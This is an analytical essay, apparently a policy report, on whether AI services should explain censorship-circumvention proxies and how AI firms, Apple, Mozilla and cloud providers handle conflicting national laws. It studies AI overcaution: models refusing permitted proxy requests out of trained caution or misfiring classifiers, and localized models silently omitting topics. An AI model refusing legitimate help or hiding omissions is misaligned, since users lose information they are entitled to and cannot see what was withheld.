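Good counts of Iranian users are hard to find. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) reviewed 7,360 posts on X and found more references to Starlink, the satellite internet service, than to any other actor. A deputy minister had just said that if Starlink spread widely, the state would have to cut the electricity to cut the internet. But Iran blocks X, so the people posting on it either live abroad or have already got past the filter.

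Leaked documents show that Geedge, a Chinese company that exports filtering technology, developed a tool to detect the servers that Psiphon's app connects to, so that Myanmar's authorities could block them nationwide. The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* (2025) describes the tool and a list of nine commercial VPNs that the company had marked as "resolved". Measurements by the Open Observatory of Network Interference show that access to Psiphon in Myanmar was very limited from June 2024 to March 2025.

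The timing is consistent with Geedge's tool causing the disruption but doesn't prove it. Keith McManamen, an analyst at Psiphon, told the newspaper that the service gained users during the worst of the disruption because other tools suffered as much or more, though Psiphon has an interest in saying so. If he is right, a service can gain users even as it gets worse, and someone in Myanmar who asks an AI for a private proxy may have already seen several well-known apps fail.

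### Who runs the greatest risk

For most users in China, the likely penalty is small. Lantern's *China (Great Firewall)*, an entry in the tool developer's research library, records two cases from April 2026. Police fined one person 300 yuan (about $42) for using LetsVPN to reach foreign platforms, and fined another, in Dalian, 500 yuan for using a different VPN to log in to Telegram.

The authorities can detain a Uyghur in the northwest for having the same app. The software and traffic may be identical to those of the man in Dalian, but the authorities already treat the Uyghur as a suspect. The danger depends more on who the user is than on what they read, and is hard to judge from a list of national laws.

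Disguising traffic better does not always make users safer. SecurityLab reported in June 2026 that Iran's security services had turned dissidents' smartphones into round-the-clock tracking devices. A proxy hides the destination of traffic from the network, but it can't protect people when their phones are already tracking them or when police search their apps at a checkpoint. Some people may be safest keeping nothing on their phones, so an AI service that only gives good instructions for using a proxy could harm them.

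### Crime on the Tor network

Criminals also use these tools. *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network cluster disproportionately in free countries* (Jardine, Lindner and Owenson, 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure how much. The study used data collected at Tor entry nodes, the servers through which users join the network, to distinguish people opening ordinary websites from people visiting onion services. Onion services, also called hidden services, are sites that can be reached only through Tor, which conceals their location. The study treats visits to them as a sign of likely illicit use.

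| Freedom House rating of the country | Share of Tor users visiting onion services |
|---|---|
| Free | 7.8% |
| Partly free | 6.7% |
| Not free | 4.8% |

On this measure, the share of Tor users doing something suspicious was about 1.6 times as high in free countries as in unfree ones, but more than nine in ten users in every group were doing nothing suspicious. These figures are averages across countries and days, so a small country counts as much as a large one.

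In *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?*, Lindner defends the measure by citing earlier research in which much of the traffic to onion services went to drug markets and child abuse imagery. The Tor Project, the nonprofit that maintains the software, objected that the study counts everything on onion services as illicit and everything on the ordinary web as legitimate. Facebook, the BBC and *The New York Times* run onion sites, as do newspapers that use SecureDrop to receive documents from whistleblowers.

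The objection is fair, and the measure also misses some harm, since people can commit fraud or harass someone on ordinary websites through Tor. More than 90% of attempted connections to onion services fail, so an attempt is weak evidence that somebody visited one. People in countries that block Tor often enter through unlisted bridges, which a count at public entry nodes would probably miss. The figure for unfree countries may therefore be more accurate for places where Tor still works normally than for China.

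Tor does carry child sexual abuse material, and *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* reviews earlier measurements of how much. In 2013, researchers found such material on 206 of 1,171 onion services, or 17.6%, and argued that support for developing these services should stop. A 2014 estimate was lower, with sexual content on 17% of onion sites and child abuse material on about half of those. The paper also cites measurements in which abuse sites were the most visited kind.

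However, most of this harm comes from one feature of one tool, Tor's onion sites. A proxy on a rented server doesn't open onion sites, and someone who wants to read a blocked newspaper doesn't need them. A filter could refuse to help find illegal onion sites and still explain how to get past a firewall. Treating both requests alike would apply evidence about harm on onion sites to people who asked only about firewalls.

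### Fraud and unsafe VPNs

The main evidence of harm from proxies concerns fraud. A bank that sees a login from a data centre may suspect that the user is hiding their real address, so fraudsters prefer the IP addresses of ordinary homes. Criminal businesses supply these addresses by secretly routing customers' traffic through other people's computers.

American authorities dismantled one such network, 911 S5, in May 2024. The Justice Department said the network had used more than 19 million internet addresses worldwide. It traced 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims to these addresses, with confirmed losses of more than $5.9 billion.

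That figure gives a realistic value for *h*, the damage from one successful harmful act in the earlier formula. Keep the invented assumptions that 2% of askers are fraudsters and that the answer raises their chance of success by five percentage points. Answering then does more good than harm if the average honest asker gains more than

0.02 × 0.05 × $10,500 / 0.98 ≈ $10.70

A few months of a cheap VPN subscription cost about that much. If the fraudsters could not succeed without the answer, the figure rises to about $214. A reporter who needs the news might value the proxy at well over $214, while a student who wants to play a game for one evening might value it at less.

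The wording of the request also makes fraud less likely. The user wants a proxy that "my network cannot recognise", but a fraudster is usually trying to avoid detection by the bank. He has little reason to hide from his own internet provider, and banks distrust the addresses of rented servers. The wording better fits someone trying to read censored material. It also fits someone smuggling files out of an employer's network, which is the harmful use that a filter has most reason to worry about here.

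The operators of 911 S5 spread their software partly through free VPN programs, including MaskVPN and DewVPN. Strangers committed crimes through the home connections of people who had installed these programs for privacy.

Other apps protect their users poorly. In 2016, Muhammad Ikram and colleagues examined 283 VPN apps from Google's Android store and found that 18% did not encrypt traffic and 38% set off at least one malware scanner. The results are ten years old and individual apps have changed since, but a user in a hurry still can't tell a safe app from an unsafe one by looking at it.

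Refusing to answer may also cause harm, because a person who gets no help from a chatbot may install whatever appears at the top of an app store, which could expose them and give criminals another IP address to use. Nobody has measured how often that happens, but companies should still consider the risk. A partial answer that only warned people against unaudited free VPNs would avoid some of it.

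### The people missing from the data

Almost every method described here misses the people most at risk. Someone who fears arrest doesn't tag a post with their location or join an experiment that logs their browsing. They also have good reason to tell a pollster they have never used a VPN. Even the survey by Habib and colleagues drew its respondents from channels for enthusiasts, where a frightened person is unlikely to spend time.

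A small calculation shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose that 2% of users face serious danger and that one in ten of them would answer a survey, compared with half of everyone else. Their share of the answers would be

(0.02 × 0.1) / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.5) ≈ 0.4%

A company that relied on the survey would think this group a fifth of its real size.

Chen and Yang checked whether their students were hiding their opinions. They asked half of them directly whether they trusted the central government. The other half reported only how many statements on a list they agreed with, which hid their answer about trust. Distrust was 68.9% with the direct question and 69.7% with the list, so the students don't seem to have been afraid to answer. This is good evidence about students in Beijing in 2015, but it can't be extended to Uyghurs in Xinjiang, whom no foreign researcher could safely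 ask.

Identity checks could also turn away the people who most need help with circumvention and admit those they were meant to stop. Under verified access, a service applies looser filters to users who prove their identity and purpose. An engineer at a VPN company can do that easily. A dissident would have to create a record linking their real name to a plan to evade the state, then trust a foreign company never to lose it or hand it over. A professional fraudster may have many stolen identities to choose from.

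### One filter for every country

A filter that treats all countries alike has to assume an average asker, which hides large differences between countries. On the most pessimistic reading of the Tor figures, which counts every visitor to an onion service as harmful, free countries would still have about 12 harmless users for each harmful one (0.922 / 0.078), and unfree countries about 20 (0.952 / 0.048). A single threshold based on free countries would therefore be too strict for unfree countries, even if everyone gained equally from an answer.

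They don't gain equally, and this probably matters more. Suppose that nine honest askers in ten gain one unit of benefit from a proxy and the tenth, who has no other route to the news, gains 50. The average benefit is then

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9

A company that assumed every user was typical would underestimate the harm of refusing by a factor of almost six. The numbers are invented, but any small group with much at stake will cause this kind of underestimate, and the surveys undercount this group.

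If a service set a separate threshold for each country, it would often apply the wrong one, because a reporter in Shanghai whose old VPN still partly works appears to be in Los Angeles or Tokyo. The service would do better to keep a single threshold, set it with the people at greatest risk in mind, and refuse when a request points to a victim.

Warnings need to vary by country, because someone in Xinjiang who relied on a warning suited to Britain could be detained. The service can provide suitable warnings without knowing where the user is. Before giving any instructions, it can warn that police in some places search phones for these apps, and let the user decide whether that applies.

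## How companies handle laws that conflict

A company that offers an AI service internationally can exclude some countries, apply one rule to everyone, vary the service by place, openly adapt it to local law, or give verified users more access than others. AI companies already do all of these. Apple, Mozilla, Google and Amazon faced similar choices about circumvention tools years earlier, so the results of their decisions are known.

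### Staying out

OpenAI lists the countries where it supports its API but publishes no separate list of unsupported ones. In *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, OpenAI says that people who use ChatGPT from an unsupported country, or offer others access there, risk losing their accounts. Anthropic likewise forbids using Claude from an unsupported region and helping others to do so.

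Staying out of a country avoids the conflict of laws almost entirely. A company with no service in China doesn't have to decide whether to explain proxies to people there, and it needs no local staff, whom the police could threaten. Anthropic gives other reasons in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025): Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and Chinese companies could use Claude to improve competing models. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms based in unsupported regions.

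The same exclusion also keeps out the reporter. Lantern's *Access Claude AI from anywhere* distinguishes countries whose governments block Claude from countries that Anthropic excludes. Mainland China belongs to both groups. Gizmodo reports that no law in Hong Kong stops people from visiting Claude's site and that the block is Anthropic's own decision. Lantern says Ethiopia, Mali and Sudan are also missing from Anthropic's list of supported countries.

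A reporter in China needs a circumvention tool to ask Claude or ChatGPT about circumvention tools, and using one breaks the service's terms. Lantern, a circumvention tool that has received US public funding, now advertises itself as a way around an American company's exclusion of users in China.

#### Why AI companies distrust proxies

AI companies have their own reasons to treat proxies as abuse. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The developers wanted to train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. They reached Claude through commercial proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed their traffic with that of unrelated customers.

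DeepSeek asked Claude in some of its requests for "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to use these alternatives to train its models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, blocking the proxies used for these requests made it slightly harder to build a chatbot that censors.

The relays have many other customers, though. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that the security firm Team Cymru counted more than 80,000 servers that help people in China reach American models. The AI company sees only the relay, which hides who its users are and where they live. Team Cymru couldn't read the prompts, so it couldn't tell distillation from other uses.

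A company's security staff see a connection that hides its origin as a warning sign, but the reporter can't connect without one. If people labeling training examples share the security team's view, they may mark a request for a disguised proxy as preparation for abusing the company's own service. There is no public evidence that this has happened, though in Anthropic's usage policy "proxy" is a verb for passing on access to Claude in a way it forbids.

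Revenue gives Anthropic a reason to be less strict. In its prospectus, Anthropic attributes 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers it later found in breach of its policies or terms. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a history of Claude account bans, puts that share at $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion, based on revenue of about $33 billion. Only part of that money came from China. Anthropic has also added a Chinese interface to Claude and accepts UnionPay, the Chinese card network, although it still does not support Claude in mainland China.

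#### What happens to people who connect anyway

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for violations of all kinds. Users appealed about 398,000 of the bans and won 42,000 appeals, or 10.6%. That success rate doesn't show how often the bans were mistaken, because users appealed only 3.5% of them, and a user correctly banned for connecting from Shanghai has little basis for an appeal.

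Location checks seem to have become stricter in the autumn. *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN* (Jin, 2026) describes a user in Hong Kong who had reached Claude through NordVPN for about six months, then received an email cancelling the account over "suspicious signals". Anthropic had not announced a new policy on VPNs. Reports earlier in the year described hidden code in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that could flag users in China. An Anthropic employee called the code an experiment to stop account abuse, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*.

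OpenAI appears to enforce its list less aggressively. People in China can generally keep a ChatGPT account with a VPN, a foreign phone number and a foreign payment method, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*. OpenAI's *Why am I getting "Sorry, you have been blocked" error* gives users who see a block page the standard advice to turn off their VPN. Doing so is harmless in Britain, but in a country that monitors visits to foreign services, it shows the network operator what the user was trying to open.

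Many of those shut out use the relays, which sell access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports that the operators cover the difference partly by using stolen credentials and by collecting users' prompts and answers to sell as training data. A reporter who asks about proxies through such a relay leaves a record of the question with an unknown reseller.

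In China, the lawful substitute for an American AI service is one that follows Chinese rules. When OpenAI cut off developers in China in 2024, Microsoft posted a guide to switching to an equivalent service from Microsoft's Chinese partner, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*. So when an American company stays out of China to avoid applying censorship rules, some of its users switch to companies that apply them.

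### One rule for everyone

A company may offer the same service everywhere because it objects to sorting people by country or because it can't do so reliably. The US government barred foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from using the Claude Fable and Mythos models. In June 2026, Anthropic complied by cutting off everybody, according to American Banker's *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude*. It seems to have done this because it couldn't reliably identify which users were foreign nationals.

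Anthropic would have needed documents from every customer to sort them by nationality, because an IP address suggests only where a user is. Businesses had the same difficulty with their own staff. A note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, suggested that clients find out which foreign employees could reach the models through other software. Americans, whom the order allowed to use Fable 5, went without it until it returned worldwide on 1 July.

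The episode concerned export control, but the same thing could happen with proxies. If a company can't tell users in China from users in Australia and doesn't want to risk breaking Chinese law, its easiest option is to refuse both groups.

A company could also apply a single permissive rule, explaining proxies to everyone and accepting that some governments might block it. This would serve the reporter in Shanghai and the woman in Sydney equally well, but the company's employees and business partners in restrictive countries would bear the risk.

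#### Google and Amazon in 2018

A rule that mentions no country can still mainly affect people in a few countries, as the end of domain fronting shows. Domain fronting made a connection appear to go to a large cloud service. The messaging app Signal used it through Google to stay reachable in Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Google stopped it in April 2018 and said that it had never been a supported feature. Signal prepared to move to Amazon, which warned that it would suspend Signal's account and announced technical changes of its own.

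The cloud companies had other customers to protect. Hackers also used domain fronting to hide, and a censor that wanted to stop one app might block a whole cloud. Russia did this the same month, blocking millions of Google and Amazon IP addresses to try to stop the messaging app Telegram. Unrelated businesses went offline.

According to Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, a well-meant campaign contributed to Google's decision to stop domain fronting. The technique didn't work in Iran because of how Google interpreted American sanctions, and several organisations pressed the company to change its interpretation. The campaign brought domain fronting to the attention of Google's leadership, who then considered whether the company should provide cover for blocked services at all. An AI company might react the same way. If its models now explain proxies only because nobody senior has considered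 the matter, public demand for a policy could lead it to adopt a stricter one.

Tor kept a similar disguise running on Microsoft's cloud for several more years, so the decisions by Google and Amazon did not end the technique at once.

### Restricting by location

Apple chose to follow each country's law. In 2017 it removed VPN apps that lacked a government licence from its Chinese App Store, and it later told two American senators that it had taken down 674 that year. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, said that Apple would rather not remove apps but follows the law wherever it does business. He hoped that China would loosen the restrictions in time, but it has since tightened them.

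The Chinese order affected iPhone owners only in China, as the Oversight Board recommends for restrictions of this kind. Within China, it affected nearly everyone with an iPhone, because the App Store is the normal way to install anything on one. People who could open an Apple account for another country could still get the apps, but they probably needed help the least.

Apple also removed VPN apps in Russia, taking down 25 in July 2024 at the regulator's request. By September, GreatFire, a group that monitors censorship in China and elsewhere, counted 98 VPN apps missing from the Russian store. Apple had stopped selling its devices in Russia in 2022, so protecting sales can't be the whole explanation. People who had already installed the apps could keep using them but no longer got updates, which matter a great deal for VPNs because censors are constantly learning to recognise them.

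In June 2024 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, hid several add-ons from users in Russia after demands from the same regulator. They included Censor Tracker, which detects blocked sites and routes around the block. The developers had received no warning, and they and digital-rights groups protested publicly. Mozilla restored the add-ons within days. It said it had restricted them temporarily while it considered Russian regulation and the risk to its community and staff.

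Mozilla's reversal shows that companies can sometimes refuse to comply, though Apple may have had more to lose by refusing, since Mozilla is owned by a nonprofit foundation and gives its browser away. The reversal also depended on someone noticing the removal. A developer whose add-on disappears from a public catalogue can complain, but no outside developer loses a listing when an AI model stops explaining something in one country, and users may mistake the refusal for a general safety rule.

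#### A VPN app inside ChatGPT

In June 2026 the company PureVPN launched an app inside ChatGPT. A user can ask which server suits a game in Germany or why a connection is slow, and ChatGPT recommends a server and supplies a link that opens the company's own program. Salivio (2026), in *PureVPN launches ChatGPT tool for VPN server access*, lists the ten markets where it is available:

- Australia, Japan and Singapore
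- Canada and the United States
- France, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland
- the United Arab Emirates

PureVPN has given no public reason for choosing these ten, so any explanation is a guess. Caution about VPN law does not explain the choice well, because the list includes the Emirates, where the legality of a VPN depends on its purpose, and omits Britain, where VPNs are legal. PureVPN may have chosen places where it has many paying customers, since most of the ten are rich countries and it promotes the app for streaming, gaming and travel.

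PureVPN's app is good evidence that OpenAI does not consider VPNs harmful in themselves. PureVPN even suggests asking which regions offer particular films or programmes. But the app selects a server from a commercial network, while the proxy request is for a disguised private server. OpenAI could approve the app and still have a filter that blocks the request.

People in Russia or China can't officially use ChatGPT, so the app is missing where ordinary VPNs are hardest to obtain.

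### Adapting to local law in the open

OpenAI has promised a more transparent form of local restriction. Its Model Spec already said that the company would be open about significant changes made because of local laws. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) adds that localization may change ChatGPT's language and tone but not "the substance or balance of facts". It also promises that if a legal requirement leads OpenAI to omit something, ChatGPT will say so in each response, name the type of information removed and explain why.

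Such a notice would tell the reporter that a state had imposed the limit, and that the information might be available elsewhere.

#### Whether a refused proxy request would produce a notice

Suppose a resident of Dubai asks ChatGPT for instructions for the disguised proxy and ChatGPT refuses. The promise covers OpenAI's own consumer products, including ChatGPT, but it applies to this refusal only if the company left the instructions out because of a legal requirement.

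As worded, the Emirati law on disguised IP addresses does not appear to require a chatbot to withhold an explanation of proxies. If the model refused because its training made it cautious, or because a classifier mistook the user for an intruder, OpenAI could truthfully say that no law had required the refusal, and the user would get an ordinary refusal message.

A promise to disclose any "legal requirement" also does not clearly cover informal pressure. An official may ask a company to be careful about VPNs without issuing an order, or the company may anticipate the request. A broader promise would cover any restriction OpenAI adopts because of a government's wishes.

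The two parts of the promise may also conflict. If a law requires ChatGPT to omit one side of a dispute, the omission changes the balance of facts even if ChatGPT tells the user about it. OpenAI does not explain which part of the promise it would then follow. It separately promises easy access to "safety-critical information," which might entitle someone in Dubai to a warning about penalties and detection if OpenAI interprets the phrase broadly.

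#### The version for the Emirates

On the day OpenAI published these promises, Semafor reported that the company was building a version of ChatGPT with G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). Unnamed people familiar with the plan said it would reflect the language, political outlook and speech restrictions of the United Arab Emirates. One person who had worked on it said the Emirates hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI officials confirmed only part of this, saying the version was for government use.

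The details were still unsettled in February. The global ChatGPT was to stay available in the Emirates, with a notice to users whenever Emirati law restricted an answer. In its own post, OpenAI mentions a pilot for students in Estonia and work with other countries it doesn't name, but not the Emirates.

OpenAI's transparency promise covers products that it provides directly to consumers, so the promise might not apply to the special version, a chatbot for government staff. The company's general red lines would still apply, including the ban on using its models for persecution or mass surveillance. But a civil servant who asked how VPNs work might get a shortened answer without learning that anything was missing.

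Albergotti reports that OpenAI adapts a model to a country by training it further. This also makes disclosure harder, because a separate filter can attach a notice whenever it blocks something, while a model trained to avoid a subject may write a smooth answer that leaves it out. Such training can spread to neighbouring subjects, as it did in the experiment by Naseh and colleagues, so OpenAI would also have to test a localized model for omissions that nobody had ordered.

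OpenAI also has commercial reasons to please Abu Dhabi. An investment company backed by G42 bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025. When OpenAI (2025) launched its programme of partnerships with governments, it promised "democratic AI" that would prevent governments from using the technology to amass control. Axios noted in *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* that the company did not say how far it would customize ChatGPT for each country. OpenAI also said it would work closely with the US government to decide where to deploy its technology, so the choice of partners is partly an American political decision.

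### Checking who is asking

If a filter can't tell a reporter from a fraudster, the company can ask users for proof, as Anthropic does for security work. Its *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved applicants models with fewer blocks, in three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Individuals can get only Defense Access. The program would matter for a proxy request only if a cyber classifier had blocked the request, and not necessarily if the model itself had refused it.

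Anthropic considers what work applicants do, whether it can confirm who they are, and whom the work ultimately serves. It also weighs the "legal and regulatory environment" and the risk that somebody could force the applicant to hand over access. Police in some countries can demand a password, but this risk counts most heavily against applicants under repressive governments.

#### Three applicants

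A circumvention developer with a company registered in Canada or the United States would have the best chance of being accepted into Anthropic's program, because it can prove its identity and the program covers security work on an organisation's own code and products. But Anthropic built the program for defence and may reject organisations whose main business is something else. A reviewer could see a tool that evades network inspection as protection for its users or as a way to defeat a security control.

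Whether the developer was covered would also depend on how the product used Claude. Code that Claude helped to write would probably be covered. But an app that let users prompt Claude for new disguises, much as the CircumVolve team prompted GPT-5.1, would count as a customer-facing product, and Anthropic is not yet accepting applications for those.

An exile group in Berlin operates under German law, which should help its case. But it may not be legally registered, and some members may use false names to protect relatives in their home country. A security service can also threaten those relatives to get into the group's account in Germany. If Anthropic considered this risk, it would be counting the group's persecution against the group.

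Members with Chinese passports also face uncertainty, even though Anthropic's rules depend on where people live and who owns their company, not on nationality. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reported in November 2026 that some users said they lost their accounts after submitting a Chinese passport, while others passed the check and kept theirs. These are the users' own reports, and the closures may have had other causes, such as an earlier login from China.

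An anonymous volunteer would fail at the first step, because Anthropic asks for a government-issued physical ID and sometimes a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. A contractor called Persona stores the images, and Anthropic promises to use them only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations. It may still have to disclose them in response to a valid legal demand. Many contributors to circumvention tools use pseudonyms for good reason. The police, for example, found the developer of Shadowsocks.

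The program also requires Anthropic to keep a record of how approved users work with the models, though some organisations are exempt. A circumvention developer's record could include a method that no censor has yet seen, and a leak could make that method useless before anyone had used it.

#### OpenAI's scheme

OpenAI opened a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. At its launch, individuals could verify their identity online, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed more permissive models could apply separately. A lone developer who had a passport and could safely identify themselves would probably have found this simpler than a review of an organisation's work and legal situation. The exile group could have had one member who was willing to be identified apply.

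OpenAI's scheme also starts with an identity check, so the anonymous volunteer would do no better under it. Neither scheme helps applicants who live in an unsupported country. A Russian developer who applied through a VPN would risk a ban just for connecting.

Instead of requiring a passport scan, an AI company could let a press-freedom group or an established tool developer vouch for applicants it knows. The group or developer would keep the applicants' names and give the company only a token. It would have to answer for the people it vouched for, and a government could pressure or infiltrate it. Vouching would still be safer for applicants than a scan, but too slow for a reporter who needs a proxy the same night.

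### What companies disclose about government demands

Outsiders can judge these choices only if they know what governments have asked for. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* covers only one kind of demand, requests for user data. Between January and June 2026, governments made 620 requests for data other than content, 146 requests for content such as conversations, and 28 emergency requests. A request for content could include a user's conversations with ChatGPT about proxies. The totals don't show which governments asked or how often OpenAI complied.

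They also don't include demands to block an answer or change how a model behaves. OpenAI publishes separate reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires companies to count orders from member states about illegal content. Those reports don't cover any requests from Russia, China or the United Arab Emirates.

Apple discloses more about its App Store, publishing yearly counts, by country, of the apps it removes at governments' demand. In 2022 it removed 1,474 apps, 1,435 of them in China. These counts give outsiders something to check, but they don't include the apps' names, so GreatFire had to establish how many VPNs had disappeared from the Russian store.

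The effects of government requests are harder to count for an AI company than for an app store, because an app is either in the store or not, while a model's answer varies with the wording of the question. After one government letter, a company might add a filter for a single phrase or retrain a model in a way that affects thousands of subjects. A useful report would therefore list the country, the law it relied on, the kind of answer affected, whether the company changed a filter or the model, and whether anyone outside that country noticed a difference.

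Even a complete list of government demands would omit restrictions that companies adopt without being asked. Anthropic excludes Hong Kong from its service, though no Hong Kong law requires it to. If a model already refuses to explain proxies out of general caution, a censor has no reason to contact the company. A company could therefore truthfully report that it had received no demands about circumvention even if its service refused every request for help with it.
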